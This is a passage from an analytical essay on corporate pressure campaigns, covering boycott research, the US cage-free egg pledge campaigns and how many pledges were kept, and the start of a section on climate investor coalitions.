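Event studies, which measure share prices around an announcement as King did, have also produced conflicting results. Several early ones found that boycotts reduced the target's value. But Koku, Akhigbe and Springer reported in 1997 that targets' shares had risen on average, and Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found little effect on companies that activists had pressed to leave apartheid South Africa. King's average loss was so small, and the variation around it so large, that a different sample could easily show an average gain. A two-day window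 also can't show whether a loss lasts. King's average suggests that investors notice boycotts, but it isn't a reliable estimate of what a boycott costs the target.

### The boycott of Target

In January 2025 the American retailer Target ended a set of diversity, equity and inclusion goals. Target said this concluded a three-year plan, but activists and Black church leaders saw it as a retreat under political pressure and called for a boycott. Sales at stores and websites open for at least a year fell by 3.8% in the first quarter. Target's chief executive attributed the fall partly to the reaction to the decision, along with tariffs and weak consumer confidence, and said the company could not reliably separate their effects.

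So this boycott probably reduced sales, though nobody knows by how much. It also had features that King found to be associated with success, including national coverage, organised leadership and a company with a reputation to lose. Yet Target had still not restored the goals when it announced that August that its chief executive would step down. One case can't refute a statistical tendency, and even in King's sample most companies did not concede.

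University of Texas at Austin's *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) lists an earlier boycott of Target from the other side, by conservatives who thought its bathroom policy too accommodating to transgender customers. If a company in this position gives in to one group, the other may start its own campaign, so the company has to weigh that possible loss before conceding. A demand that divides the public is therefore harder to win than the amount of coverage would suggest. The concession is also harder to preserve, because a change of government can make the opposing side the greater threat.

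### Boycotts missing from the data

King's data contain only boycotts that at least one national newspaper reported. McDonnell and King point out that companies probably ignored most of the others, in which case including them would make the link between coverage and response look stronger. It would also lower the success rate. If there were two unreported targets for every target in King's 2008 sample, and none of the unreported ones conceded, the share of successful boycotts would fall from 37% to about 12%.

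Some of the easiest victories are also missing. If a company gives in early, as Lowe's did to the Rainforest Action Network, newspapers may have no boycott to report. Nobody has counted the unnoticed failures or the private successes, so the true rate could be well below King's figure or, less plausibly, above it.

The period King studied also matters. King found 189 targets in sixteen years, or about twelve a year. The University of Texas at Austin noted that a single anti-Trump campaign, #GrabYourWallet, had called boycotts of more than 50 companies in roughly 200 days, and argued that each new boycott makes the others less likely to succeed. Social media make boycotts easier to start, as the organisers of one against ChatGPT have since found, but people can still follow only so many.

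The largest gap in these studies is what happened after companies conceded. King tracked companies for only six months, so one that made a promise in the fifth month and abandoned it in the eighth still counts as having conceded. The studies did not measure which promises companies kept. They therefore offer evidence about how to obtain a commitment, but almost none about how to make it last. Getting that evidence requires someone to record each deadline and check whether the company met it, as animal welfare groups have done with cage-free egg pledges.

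## Case histories: how campaigners won the cage-free egg pledges

Boycott statistics show how often companies gave in, but very little of what happened in private beforehand. We know much more about the private part of the egg campaigns, because campaigners, their main funder and several journalists have described it.

At the start of 2015, cage-free pledges covered fewer than 5% of American laying hens. About two years later, more than 200 companies, including the 25 largest grocers, had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* cites a government estimate that these pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70% of the country's non-organic laying hens.

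### What the campaigners asked for

A battery cage is a wire cage about the size of a microwave oven and typically holds 4 to 11 hens. Industry guidelines allow each hen 67 square inches, less than three quarters of a sheet of letter paper. The hens cannot flap their wings, perch or lay eggs in a nest. In a cage-free barn they can do all three and have about twice the floor space, but they don't necessarily go outdoors.

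Restaurants and grocers don't keep hens, so a cage-free pledge is a promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain year. The deadline had to be years away, because fewer than one American hen in ten was cage-free in 2015 and a cage-free henhouse costs two to three times as much to build as a caged one. Most companies chose 2025. The theory suggests that a distant deadline like this makes a promise easier to give and easier to break.

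Campaigners could have settled for "enriched" cages, which give each hen somewhat more room than a battery cage, a perch and a nesting area. Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, cited a Dutch review in *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms* (2016) that rated hens' welfare from 0 to 10. Battery cages scored 0, enriched cages 2.3 and every cage-free system at least 5.8. But an American study funded by the egg industry and food companies found that cage-free hens died at twice the rate of caged ones. Bollard objected that the farm in the study had reared its cage-free hens partly in cages and had never managed a cage-free barn before.

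### Talks first, then an ultimatum

The Humane Society of the United States, an animal welfare charity, began pressing food companies about cages in the mid-2000s. Its early victories were small. Burger King and the pancake chain IHOP, for example, agreed to buy between 2% and 5% of their eggs cage-free. But egg producers had to build some cage-free barns to fill these orders, which made later expansion easier. Advocates also held multi-day sessions every year to help companies' food buyers write and carry out policies. They even filed shareholder proposals that thanked companies for what they had already done.

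In 2011 the Humane Society made a deal with the egg producers' trade association to lobby together for a federal law requiring enriched cages. Its corporate campaigners turned to campaigning against gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant pigs. Congress never passed the law, and the deal collapsed in 2014. Until then, different farm animal groups had asked companies for different things. Most of the major groups now agreed, for the first time, to concentrate on a single demand, that companies stop buying eggs from caged hens.

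The Humane League, a smaller and more confrontational group, developed a routine for making this demand. David Coman-Hidy, who led the group, explained to Animal Charity Evaluators, an organisation that assesses animal charities, how it began. The group emailed the leaders of many companies, named competitors that had already changed their policies, and asked what each company planned to do. Often nobody replied. When a company agreed to meet, the campaigners outlined the campaign they would run if the company refused the demand.

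Open Philanthropy describes one of these meetings, at the headquarters of the French retailer Carrefour in September 2016. Aaron Ross of The Humane League told the executives that protesters in chicken costumes would appear at their offices and shops, and that advertisements would link Carrefour to animal cruelty. The two sides couldn't agree on a deadline that day, but Carrefour made the pledge a few months later. The other leading French retailers soon followed.

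Some companies gave in much faster. The table shows five cases from December 2015 that appear in Open Philanthropy's *The Humane League*. The descriptions come from The Humane League itself, which gave them to Open Philanthropy, its funder.

| Company | What The Humane League did | When the company pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Caribbean | Met the company's leaders on 3 December | The same day |
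| Grupo Bimbo | Said it would launch a campaign on 5 December | 4 December |
| Owner of Einstein Bagels, Caribou Coffee and Peet's | Said it would launch campaigns on 15 December | 14 December |
| Carnival Cruises | Launched a campaign | Less than 24 hours later |
| Shake Shack | Launched a campaign | Less than a week later |

Ross says that negotiation alone, without a public campaign, produces the overwhelming majority of these commitments. But a commitment won by threatening a campaign is still a result of confrontation, even if the campaign never happens. Grupo Bimbo had met the campaigners repeatedly without agreeing to anything, and it produced a timetable only the day before its deadline.

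Companies that held out faced petitions, videos of caged hens, protests outside their shops and advertisements around their headquarters. In The Chicken Coup's *The 200-Person Revolution*, an activist who joined The Humane League in 2019 recalls protests of only six to twelve people and estimates that the group had 100 to 200 active volunteers nationwide. So few people could hardly reduce a national chain's sales by boycotting it. As in King's boycott data, the threat was mainly to the company's reputation.

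### McDonald's gives in

The first big pledges of 2015 came from Sodexo, Aramark and Compass, caterers that run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices. Paul Shapiro of the Humane Society had lobbied McDonald's, a more famous target, for years, and the company had always told him that there weren't enough cage-free eggs on the market.

On 9 September 2015, McDonald's (2015) announced that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. Its American restaurants were buying about 2 billion eggs a year, only 13 million of them cage-free. Shapiro estimated that the change would affect about eight million hens (Strom, 2015, *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*). That is a small part of the national flock, but Taco Bell, Wendy's and other large chains made similar pledges over the following months.

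The announcement credited customers' "changing expectations" and did not mention campaigners. Kowitt's *Inside McDonald's Bold Decision to Go Cage-Free* (2016), the fullest account of the decision, gives several causes. Sales were falling, and the company wanted to improve the image of its food. Steve Easterbrook, who became chief executive in March 2015, had previously run the British business, which already used free-range eggs. Campaigners in Britain had contacted him about the issue, according to Open Philanthropy. But Kowitt found that the cage-free plan was already in progress when he took over, and that he mainly sped it up.

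McDonald's had also helped found the coalition behind the industry-funded study, and the results pointed towards enriched cages. The company rejected that option because the public had never heard of enriched cages and would have given it no credit for paying for them. Hugues Labrecque, who managed McDonald's egg supply at the agricultural company Cargill, said that consumers "had no clue what enriched was". The campaigners' demand for cage-free eggs was more expensive to meet, but easy to explain to customers.

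### The grocers follow one another

Grocers resisted longer than restaurants, perhaps because shoppers see the price of a carton of eggs but not of the egg in a sandwich. Costco's chief executive at first refused to adopt a cage-free policy, but the company gave in months later as the campaign against it grew.

In January 2016, with new money from Open Philanthropy, Mercy For Animals launched a large campaign against Safeway, a supermarket chain owned by Albertsons. The group collected more than 65,000 signatures, protested at Safeway's headquarters and published open letters from the actor Joaquin Phoenix and the television host Bob Barker. Albertsons and Safeway made cage-free pledges in early March.

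Kroger, the country's largest supermarket chain, made the same promise on 2 March, a day after The Humane League launched a campaign against it, according to The Daily Meal's *Kroger Supermarket Chain Will Switch to 100 Percent Cage-Free Eggs by 2025*. A company that large is unlikely to have planned such a change in a day. Its managers may have been preparing it for some time, in which case the campaign affected only the date of the announcement, or they may have been reacting to Albertsons.

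Supervalu pledged at the end of March, after working out its policy with Mercy For Animals. Walmart, America's biggest food seller, followed on 5 April. All of these grocers set a 2025 deadline, and Fortune (2016) noted that Walmart's matched its rivals'. Wayne Pacelle, the Humane Society's chief executive, said the group had been working with Walmart for a decade and had often visited its headquarters (D'Innocenzio, 2016, *Wal-Mart pledges commitment to cage free eggs by 2025*).

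The estimated effect of the pledges more than doubled in these few weeks. In mid-February, Open Philanthropy estimated that pledges from around 100 companies would spare 60 million hens a year from cages. By the end of March, before Walmart had joined, Bollard estimated the number at 125 million.

As the theory predicted, concessions clustered within each industry, and campaigners had planned for this. They targeted caterers first, then fast food chains, food manufacturers and finally grocers, using each pledge to press the company's competitors. Competitors reacted even faster in a later campaign over chickens raised for meat. Aramark held out for five weeks before committing, and its largest competitor, Compass, made the same commitment within 30 minutes, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with David Coman-Hidy of The Humane League*.

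### Did the campaigns cause the pledges?

Bollard is confident companies would not have made these pledges without advocates. Part of the evidence is timing, as with Costco and Grupo Bimbo. Many companies announced their pledges in joint press releases with the campaigners, which suggests the two sides negotiated the terms. Bollard also checked the campaigners' accounts with senior executives at two of the companies.

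Bollard also gives the example of Burger King, which promised to go cage-free in April 2012 without starting a trend. The next month McDonald's promised to eliminate gestation crates, after the investor Carl Icahn had threatened to seek a seat on its board. Advocates spent the next two years persuading other companies to eliminate the crates too, and in that time, Bollard says, no other major food company pledged to go cage-free. The cage-free pledges resumed only when advocates returned to campaigning for them in late 2014.

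This comparison is useful but imperfect. *How the Humane Society convinced nearly 100 food companies* (Shanker, 2015) records that Sodexo promised in August 2012 to switch all its shell eggs, though not its liquid eggs, to cage-free. Legal conditions also changed along with the advocates' attention. Until 2014, companies had a reason to wait because a federal law might have made enriched cages the national standard, and in January 2015 a California law on space for hens took effect.

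Customer demand, the explanation companies prefer, looks weak on its own. When companies were making the pledges, cage-free eggs cost about three times as much as ordinary ones and made up less than 10% of the market (Brulliard, 2016, *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement*). McDonald's executives told an egg industry meeting that they were thinking of future customers, WATTAgNet reported. Campaigners may therefore have had an influence, since their videos helped shape what companies expected those customers to want.

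Bollard is much less sure that campaigning won the later pledges. In *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, Bollard wrote that "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" after the early pledges. Open Philanthropy made its $3 million in grants for these campaigns after McDonald's had pledged. Bollard worried that the grants had been "superfluous", but thought the grocers would not have pledged so soon without the campaigns they funded.

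Estimates of what the campaigns achieved depend heavily on how much sooner the pledges came because of them. Bollard calculated that the campaigns spared hens about 250 years in cages for every dollar spent, assuming they brought the pledges forward by five years. If the campaigns brought the pledges forward by only one year, the figure would be 50. Open Philanthropy called the five-year assumption "fairly arbitrary" in February 2016, and Bollard called it "very conservative" a month later.

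Campaigners also disagree about what persuaded the companies. Josh Balk, who negotiated for the Humane Society, usually started with a polite email to the chief executive and then presented facts, photographs and videos without blaming anyone. Tod MacKenzie, Aramark's head of public affairs, told Shanker that this approach kept both sides from becoming entrenched. The Humane League puts more weight on pressure. Its tactics have irritated some executives, but the group says these tactics bring companies to the negotiating table.

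Sodexo's case suggests that a company can experience collaboration and confrontation at once. It worked with the Humane Society for years, but dozens of its university clients, prompted by The Humane League, also asked it to go cage-free. Sodexo later asked The Humane League how to avoid similar campaigns. The pressure may well have made the company easier for a polite negotiator to talk to.

Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the story. Campaigners want credit and funding, Open Philanthropy was judging campaigns it had paid for or was about to pay for, and companies would rather say they listened to customers than admit they yielded to a threat. The accounts are fairly reliable on dates and the order of events, because companies and journalists could contradict them. Claims about what would have happened otherwise rest mainly on the participants' judgement.

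These case histories also focus on successes. By early 2016 The Humane League had helped to win at least 67 cage-free pledges and had a list of about 400 target companies, but it had approached only a fraction of them. Open Philanthropy did not report how many companies had heard the same threat and refused, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

### Why a few large buyers mattered

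*A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (Open Philanthropy, 2025) summarises a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Shane Hamilton, a historian at the University of York. Hamilton attributes the victories partly to a group of advocates who became more pragmatic around 2000, and to donors who paid for professional staff. He also stresses the structure of the food industry. The four largest food retailers in the United States had 13% of the market in 1990 and later reached 33%. Campaigners could therefore affect millions of hens by persuading one company, which had a valuable brand to protect.

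Experience in India supports this. Many eggs there pass through informal markets, so campaigners have few large companies to target. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* adds that campaigns probably work best when there are a few large buyers but many smaller producers, because a few powerful producers could resist together. It bases this partly on theory and expert opinion.

The concentration of buyers can't explain the timing of the pledges, because the same large buyers already dominated the market in 2012. Concentration also wasn't enough to change pork production much. More than 60 food companies had promised to stop buying pork from farms that used gestation crates. But in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard, February 23, 2017*, Bollard said that pork producers had done little in response, possibly because they didn't expect the companies to follow through.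 Egg producers, by contrast, accepted fairly easily that they would have to change.

Even among egg buyers, not every company kept its pledge. McDonald's reached its goal nearly two years early. Kroger made the same pledge six months after McDonald's, but in 2022 it cut its target to 70% cage-free eggs by 2030.

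## Tracking data: how many cage-free pledges were kept

Published figures on how many cage-free pledges companies kept seem to conflict. In August 2025 the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal groups, announced that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024 (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, 2025). Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a guide from a research group that serves animal advocates, reports 64% for pledges due by the end of 2025 and 6% for a similar pledge on chickens raised for meat. About 48% of American hens were cage-free in 2026, although analysts had once expected the pledges to cover about 70% of the country's non-organic hens.

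All of these figures can be right. They cover different deadlines and different promises, and some count companies while others count hens.

### The large batch due in 2025

The 92% fulfillment rate covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. More than 1,000 other pledges, about 40% of the worldwide total, came due in 2025. Faunalytics took its figures in February 2026 from Chicken Watch, the animal groups' tracker. By then, companies had fulfilled 93% of the pledges due earlier, but only 64% with the 2025 pledges included.

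A rough calculation gives the rate for the 2025 batch alone. If there were 1,147 older pledges and companies fulfilled 93% of them, that is about 1,067. Adding 1,000 pledges for 2025 makes 2,147, of which companies fulfilled 64%, or about 1,374. The difference is 307, so companies had fulfilled about three in ten of the pledges due in 2025.

This comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 pledges, because the trackers count a pledge as fulfilled even if the company was late. Companies with earlier deadlines had at least an extra year to finish, while those with a 2025 deadline had two extra months. When Carley Betts, who works on the alliance's report, posted the 92% online, a reader suggested counting only the pledges that companies fulfilled by the end of the year they were due. Nobody seems to have published that figure. The 2025 rate will probably rise as late companies finish, but some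 companies have dropped the goal and won't add to it.

The companies that chose early deadlines were probably also the ones that found the change easiest. Sarfas wrote that the record up to 2024 "bodes well" for the hens, but it was a poor guide to the following year. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), an article on American caterers, still quoted the old 92% figure in May 2026, months after the largest deadline had passed.

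The count is also all or nothing. Trackers count a pledge as fulfilled when the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free, which they check against its published reports, its suppliers or an outside audit. A chain at 95% therefore counts as a failure, just like one that has done nothing. But a company can reach 100% while still using some caged eggs, through credits that pay for extra cage-free eggs in one place to offset caged eggs used in another. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, on reaching 100% worldwide, although only 62% of its total in Asia was physical cage-free eggs and credits made up part of the rest.

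### Counting hens instead of companies

Suppose nine restaurant chains each buy the eggs of 1 million hens and one grocer buys the eggs of 20 million. If the restaurants go cage-free and the grocer doesn't, 90% of the companies have kept their pledges, but only 31% of the hens are out of cages.

Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) reports that supermarkets sell more than half of the eggs in the United States. Costco, Trader Joe's and BJ's Wholesale have mostly kept their pledges, but Walmart, Kroger and Publix are far behind, and Aldi, Albertsons and others don't publish their progress. Josh Balk, who once negotiated for the Humane Society and now runs the Accountability Board, told Vox that grocers are the main reason the national cage-free share is 48% rather than 80%.

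The 48% figure, from the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*, includes organic hens, which have to be cage-free anyway. Estimates of what the pledges would require exclude these hens. In October 2016, WATTAgNet reported a government estimate that companies would need 213.8 million non-organic cage-free hens by 2026. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that there were 126.9 million in mid-2026. That is about 44% of the non-organic flock and about three fifths of the estimated need, but more than seven times the 16.6 million there were in 2016.

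Egg producers expected the shortfall. In a survey by the industry's cooperative, United Egg Producers (2023), they predicted that cage-free eggs would reach 51% of production by January 2026, far less than the pledges implied and close to what happened. They said they would be more willing to convert if buyers offered contracts that covered their costs and guaranteed a margin. Public pledges didn't guarantee either, and producers seem to have given them little weight.

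The gap between the share of pledges fulfilled and the share of hens kept cage-free can be even wider elsewhere. Companies had fulfilled 58% of the pledges in Asia that were due by 2025, according to Faunalytics. But Uehara-Cavalier found in *Cage-Free Egg Market Prevalence In Japan And Future Strategy* (2026) that cage-free eggs make up just 1.12% of the market in Japan. Even a high fulfilment rate helps few hens if few large egg buyers have made a pledge.

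### Why the chicken pledge fared worse

In 2016 campaigners began asking companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. It requires more space, better housing, less cruel slaughter, slower-growing breeds and checks by an outside party. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025. The rate was 35% in Europe and 1% in North America. Three quarters of the companies had published nothing about their progress.

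The difference in cost, which is the usual explanation, doesn't seem large enough to explain such different results. Faunalytics reports that meeting the chicken standard adds 6% to 22% to production costs, while American egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8% to 19% or more. These estimates come from different sources and aren't strictly comparable.

The kind of cost may matter more. Much of the expense of going cage-free is a one-time investment in the barn, but slower-growing chickens need more feed, water and land with every flock, and each farm produces less meat. In Britain, many companies have given chickens more space but resist changing the breed. A company that meets four of the five requirements still counts as having failed, so the 6% understates the actual change for the birds. The campaign is also about a decade younger than the egg campaign.

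The Netherlands is an exception. Its whole chicken industry now meets a standard higher than the Better Chicken Commitment. Research on the Dutch case attributes the rapid change to several large retailers, which decided in 2012 to stop selling conventional chicken. Because they acted together, none had to fear a cheaper rival.

### A study of 44 countries

Counting fulfilled pledges can't show whether the pledges moved any hens, because some farms would have changed anyway. Mendez and Peacock (2023), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to separate the effect of the pledges from everything else. They collected yearly data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018: the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of pledges so far, whether the country had a law against cages, and how many birds had died in outbreaks of bird flu. In simplified form,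 their model is

cage-free share = f(a × pledges + b × law + c × bird flu deaths + year effect + country effect)

The function f keeps the predicted share between 0 and 100%. The year effect accounts for changes that affected all the countries at once. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries; for example, Swiss shoppers may care more about hens than American shoppers do. The remaining variation shows whether a country's cage-free share rose faster as it gained pledges.

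Each pledge raised a country's cage-free share by an average of 0.035 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.06. For Canada, which gained 16 pledges in 2017, Mendez and Peacock calculate an increase of 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

The estimated effect of laws was 0.04 points, almost zero, but so imprecise that a law might have lowered the share by 5.7 points or raised it by 5.8. The estimate also groups together very different laws. The European Union's ban, which took effect in 2012, still allowed enriched cages, so farmers could comply while keeping all their hens in cages.

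The results also depend heavily on the model. In the simpler linear models that Mendez and Peacock ran as a check, a law raised the cage-free share by a statistically significant 5.2 points, while the effect of a pledge fell to 0.014 points and was no longer significant. They prefer their main model because a linear one ignores the fact that a share must fall between 0 and 100%. That is a good reason, but I have only limited confidence in a finding that changes this much between two reasonable methods.

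Causation could also run the other way, since companies may promise cage-free eggs because they see farmers building cage-free barns. To test for this, Mendez and Peacock used only the variation in pledges that came from pressure campaigns, which target food companies and hardly ever farmers. They found no sign of reverse causation, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a bias as large as the effect itself. The test also assumes that campaigners did not favour countries where farmers were about to change anyway, so the selection problem applies here too.

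In the data, a pledge from Walmart counts the same as one from a small café chain, which probably hides large effects from the biggest buyers. The data also leave out egg prices, which could make the estimated effect too large. They end in 2018, before most deadlines and before most American states had enforced any ban. Mendez and Peacock were working for the research arm of The Humane League when they planned the study, though they published their analysis plan in advance and made most of the data public. They place "moderate confidence" in their findings. The study is some evidence that pledges affected farms, but it can't show whether pledges or laws had the larger effect.

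### How much state laws contributed

Ten American states have passed laws requiring cage-free eggs, according to Poultry Times: Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah and Washington. Most of these laws also ban the sale of eggs from caged hens kept out of state, so a farm in Iowa has to comply if it wants to sell in California. Government economists expected sales bans to cover nearly 25% of the American population by 2026, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*.

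If people in those states eat as many eggs as other Americans, supplying them takes almost a quarter of the national flock, which equals about half of all cage-free hens. Some of these people would have bought cage-free eggs without a law, and some of their shops and restaurants had made pledges, so half is closer to an upper limit than a best guess of the laws' effect. Still, much of the progress since 2015 might have happened even if every company had ignored its pledge.

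The laws also changed what shops charge. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) compares prices at Target in the spring of 2025. In Chicago, the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen $2.99. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. A cage-free dozen cost only 19 cents more to produce than a caged one, so most of the price difference in Chicago was probably extra profit from shoppers willing to pay more for cage-free. Where caged eggs are banned, a supermarket can make cage-free its basic egg without losing customers to rivals that sell cheaper caged ones.

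Hotels show a similar pattern across countries. Caputo and Sun (2026), summarised in Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation*, interviewed 12 professionals from seven hotel groups and analysed confidential purchasing data. Hotels that a brand manages itself can reach 80% to 90% cage-free in regions with strong laws, but are often below half in most of Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. A hotel industry body commissioned the research and had an interest in blaming slow progress on governments. Even so, the contrast appears within single companies that made one worldwide promise.

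Laws can be reversed too. Nevada suspended its ban for 120 days in 2025 when eggs were expensive, and Arizona postponed its ban by seven years. The federal agriculture secretary was urging Congress to override every state ban on selling caged eggs.

### Companies that retreated

Walmart was the first big American grocer to back away. It said its customers and suppliers had "not kept pace with our aspiration" to go cage-free, although its 2016 announcement was a pledge with a deadline. Kroger lowered its goal soon afterwards. Target waited to back away until egg prices were high and it could blame bird flu. Albertsons and the hotel company Marriott quietly removed their promises to reach 100%.

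In October 2026, animal advocates gathered in Bangkok to press ten multinationals that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. None had confirmed doing so in Asia. The advocates' press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), compares what the companies have reported for different regions. The table combines some of its figures with those from Bollard and Buckland and from Ahold Delhaize USA's *Advancing Animal Welfare* (2026).

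| Company | Scope of the 2025 pledge | Cage-free share reported or estimated | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | United States | At least 25% (mid-2025) | Missed its deadline |
| Kroger | United States | At least 25% (mid-2025) | 70% by 2030 |
| Ahold Delhaize USA | United States | 29% of eggs sold (2025) | 100% by 2032 |
| Unilever | Worldwide | 100% in Europe and North America, 7% in Asia and Oceania (2023) | Has said it will end its worldwide goal |
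| IHG Hotels & Resorts | Worldwide | 99.2% of US hotels, none in Greater China (2025) | No target date |
| Grupo Bimbo | Worldwide | 46% in North America (2025) | No new date |

Unilever's case is awkward for the trackers because the Open Wing Alliance had praised its efforts in August 2025. Kraft Heinz also narrowed its promise. Its September 2026 policy covers North America and Europe, and elsewhere the company will only "monitor the availability and affordability" of cage-free eggs. Grupo Bimbo made its pledge in 2015 under threat of a campaign, but ten years later it had still not fully switched to cage-free eggs.

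Companies mostly blame missed pledges on customers, prices or supply. For a grocer, the most serious of these problems is losing customers. In one American study, 55% of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs, and they can go to a competitor if a shop stops selling cheaper ones. But Costco and Trader Joe's face the same risk, and they still switched to cage-free eggs.

Short supply is a weaker excuse for missed pledges in the United States. In a survey published in January 2025, about half of the large egg producers expected no shortage of cage-free eggs that year or the next, and nearly all the others expected only brief ones. Bollard and Buckland add that companies such as Chick-fil-A had made little progress before bird flu struck. They work for a funder of the campaigns, which gives them a reason to be unsympathetic, but later events support them. In early 2026, retail egg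 prices fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen, and the cage-free flock was 16% larger than a year before (Agri-Pulse, 2026).

The shortage is more real in Asia. Cage-free eggs can cost 80% to 300% more than conventional eggs in developing markets, compared with 20% to 35% more in the United States. Yet Hilton reports 100% cage-free eggs at its managed hotels in the Philippines and more than 95% in Thailand and Malaysia, so a determined buyer can find them in at least some of these countries.

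### Ahold Delhaize changes course

Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion, Stop & Shop and other American chains, had also promised to go cage-free by the end of 2025. In December 2024 it moved the deadline to 2032. Several of the largest American animal groups then spent a year campaigning against the company. They protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and ran ads in New England during the Super Bowl. In November 2025 they delivered a petition with over 6,000 names to its Hannaford chain.

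In March 2026 the company accepted goals for cage-free eggs to make up 35% of its egg sales in 2026, 56% in 2028, 70% in 2030 and 100% in 2032. It promised to report its progress annually, and will also label cage-free eggs on the shelves of all its American stores.

The campaigners did not win back the original deadline. The goals for 2030 and 2032 were already company policy, so the agreement mainly added the two earlier goals and the yearly reports. Greene (2026), in *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition*, fairly describes the agreement as a "transparency framework". McInnis (2026), in *Campaign ends as Ahold Delhaize agrees to improving standards for animals*, makes it sound like a new promise to abandon cages. The largest step, from 70% to 100%, comes in the last two years, and the company has made it subject to the rules of WIC, a federal programme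 that helps low-income mothers buy food.

Even so, a failure would become visible sooner under the agreement. Ahold Delhaize could have sold mostly caged eggs for years under the old policy before missing a target, but its first target is now in 2026. The company had reached 31% in January, so that target is within reach. The 21-point increase due by 2028 will be a better test.

The campaign took a lot of effort for what it gained. Many of the movement's strongest groups worked for a year to put one grocer back on a schedule seven years late, and Walmart and Kroger are both larger. If each broken promise takes this much effort, campaigners can deal with only a few, and the other companies know it. Vox described the campaign as a test of whether pressure could still work, so part of its value may depend on how other grocers respond.

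### What set the kept pledges apart

Nobody has tested which features of a pledge make companies keep it. Faunalytics points out that testing this would require a shared database recording which companies campaigners approached, when and how. Still, the cases suggest some patterns.

A date is useful mainly because everyone can see when a company has missed it, but it is far from enough, since the broken pledges had dates too. Companies that retreat from a pledge often avoid setting a new date. The hotel group Radisson, for instance, says it will concentrate on implementation rather than on new "time-bound public targets". Interim goals like those at Ahold Delhaize make a distant date harder to postpone.

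The pledge also has to name a share that outsiders can measure, and the choice of measure can make a company's progress look greater than it is. Ahold Delhaize says 65% of the egg products on its shelves are cage-free, but those products account for only 29% of the eggs it sells. IHG counts a hotel as "aligned" with its commitment if the hotel serves no eggs or is in a market that regulates them. The cage-free share of all eggs bought would be harder to inflate.

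Companies that keep their cage-free pledges tend to report their progress, and a failure to report is often a bad sign. Reporting may not cause the success, since companies with good results are more willing to publish them. But regular figures let campaigners notice a delay while there is still time to object. Some hotel companies can't report properly because they don't know what their own hotels buy. They also have less control over franchised hotels, whose owners choose their own suppliers, and these are 20 to 50 percentage points behind the hotels that the brand manages itself.

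Someone also has to be ready to act on the figures. Ahold Delhaize made concessions only after groups that had tracked its pledge for years began campaigning again.

The clearest difference between success and failure is whether a law requires the change. Supermarkets that call cage-free eggs too expensive or unpopular sell only cage-free eggs in states that ban eggs from caged hens. Consumer law may eventually give voluntary pledges some of the same force. In March 2026 the nonprofit Animal Outlook sued Aldi in Washington, DC, according to Silicon Canals. Animal Outlook accuses the grocer of advertising for a decade that its eggs would be cage-free by 2025 while still buying from farms with cages.

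## Quasi-experiments and votes: what climate-minded shareholders obtained

Animal groups could check the egg pledges company by company, but they couldn't show what the same companies would have done without a campaign. Research on climate-minded shareholders comes closer to showing this. The largest investor coalition on climate change chose its first targets by a formula, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that the formula didn't select.

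Shareholders who want a company to change usually begin with private talks. If these fail, an investor in an American company can file a proposal, a short request that normally goes on the ballot at the annual meeting. The company may then offer a promise if the investor withdraws the proposal. If they don't reach a deal, shareholders vote on the proposal, though the result is usually only advisory. The most drastic step is to nominate rival candidates for the board of directors, because that vote is binding. Withdrawing a proposal in exchange for a promise combines collaboration with confrontation, like the egg campaigns that ended when companies signed the day before the protests.

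### A coalition of investors and its list of polluters

The coalition, Climate Action 100+, started in December 2017 with 225 investors managing $26 trillion and had grown by 2023 to more than 700 managing $68 trillion. Members promise to urge the companies they invest in to act in line with the Paris Agreement, and a small group of investors handles the talks with each company on a list of large polluters. Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, calculated that members' combined stake in these companies rose from an average of 4% to 19.5% over the same years. The coalition asked for board oversight of climate risk, better reporting, and targets for cutting emissions.

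IGCC, an investor network that helps run the coalition, reports in *2024 company assessments show decarbonisation is underway* that 65% of the companies on the list had reduced their emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output) in the past year. Rives (2024) reports that 22 of the 29 power companies on the list had done so over three years, although fewer than half were on track to meet their climate goals. But cheap gas, wind and solar power were replacing coal anyway, so power companies that weren't on the list may have improved just as much.

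Hastreiter dealt with this problem by using a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change at listed companies with the change at similar unlisted ones over the same period:

effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before)

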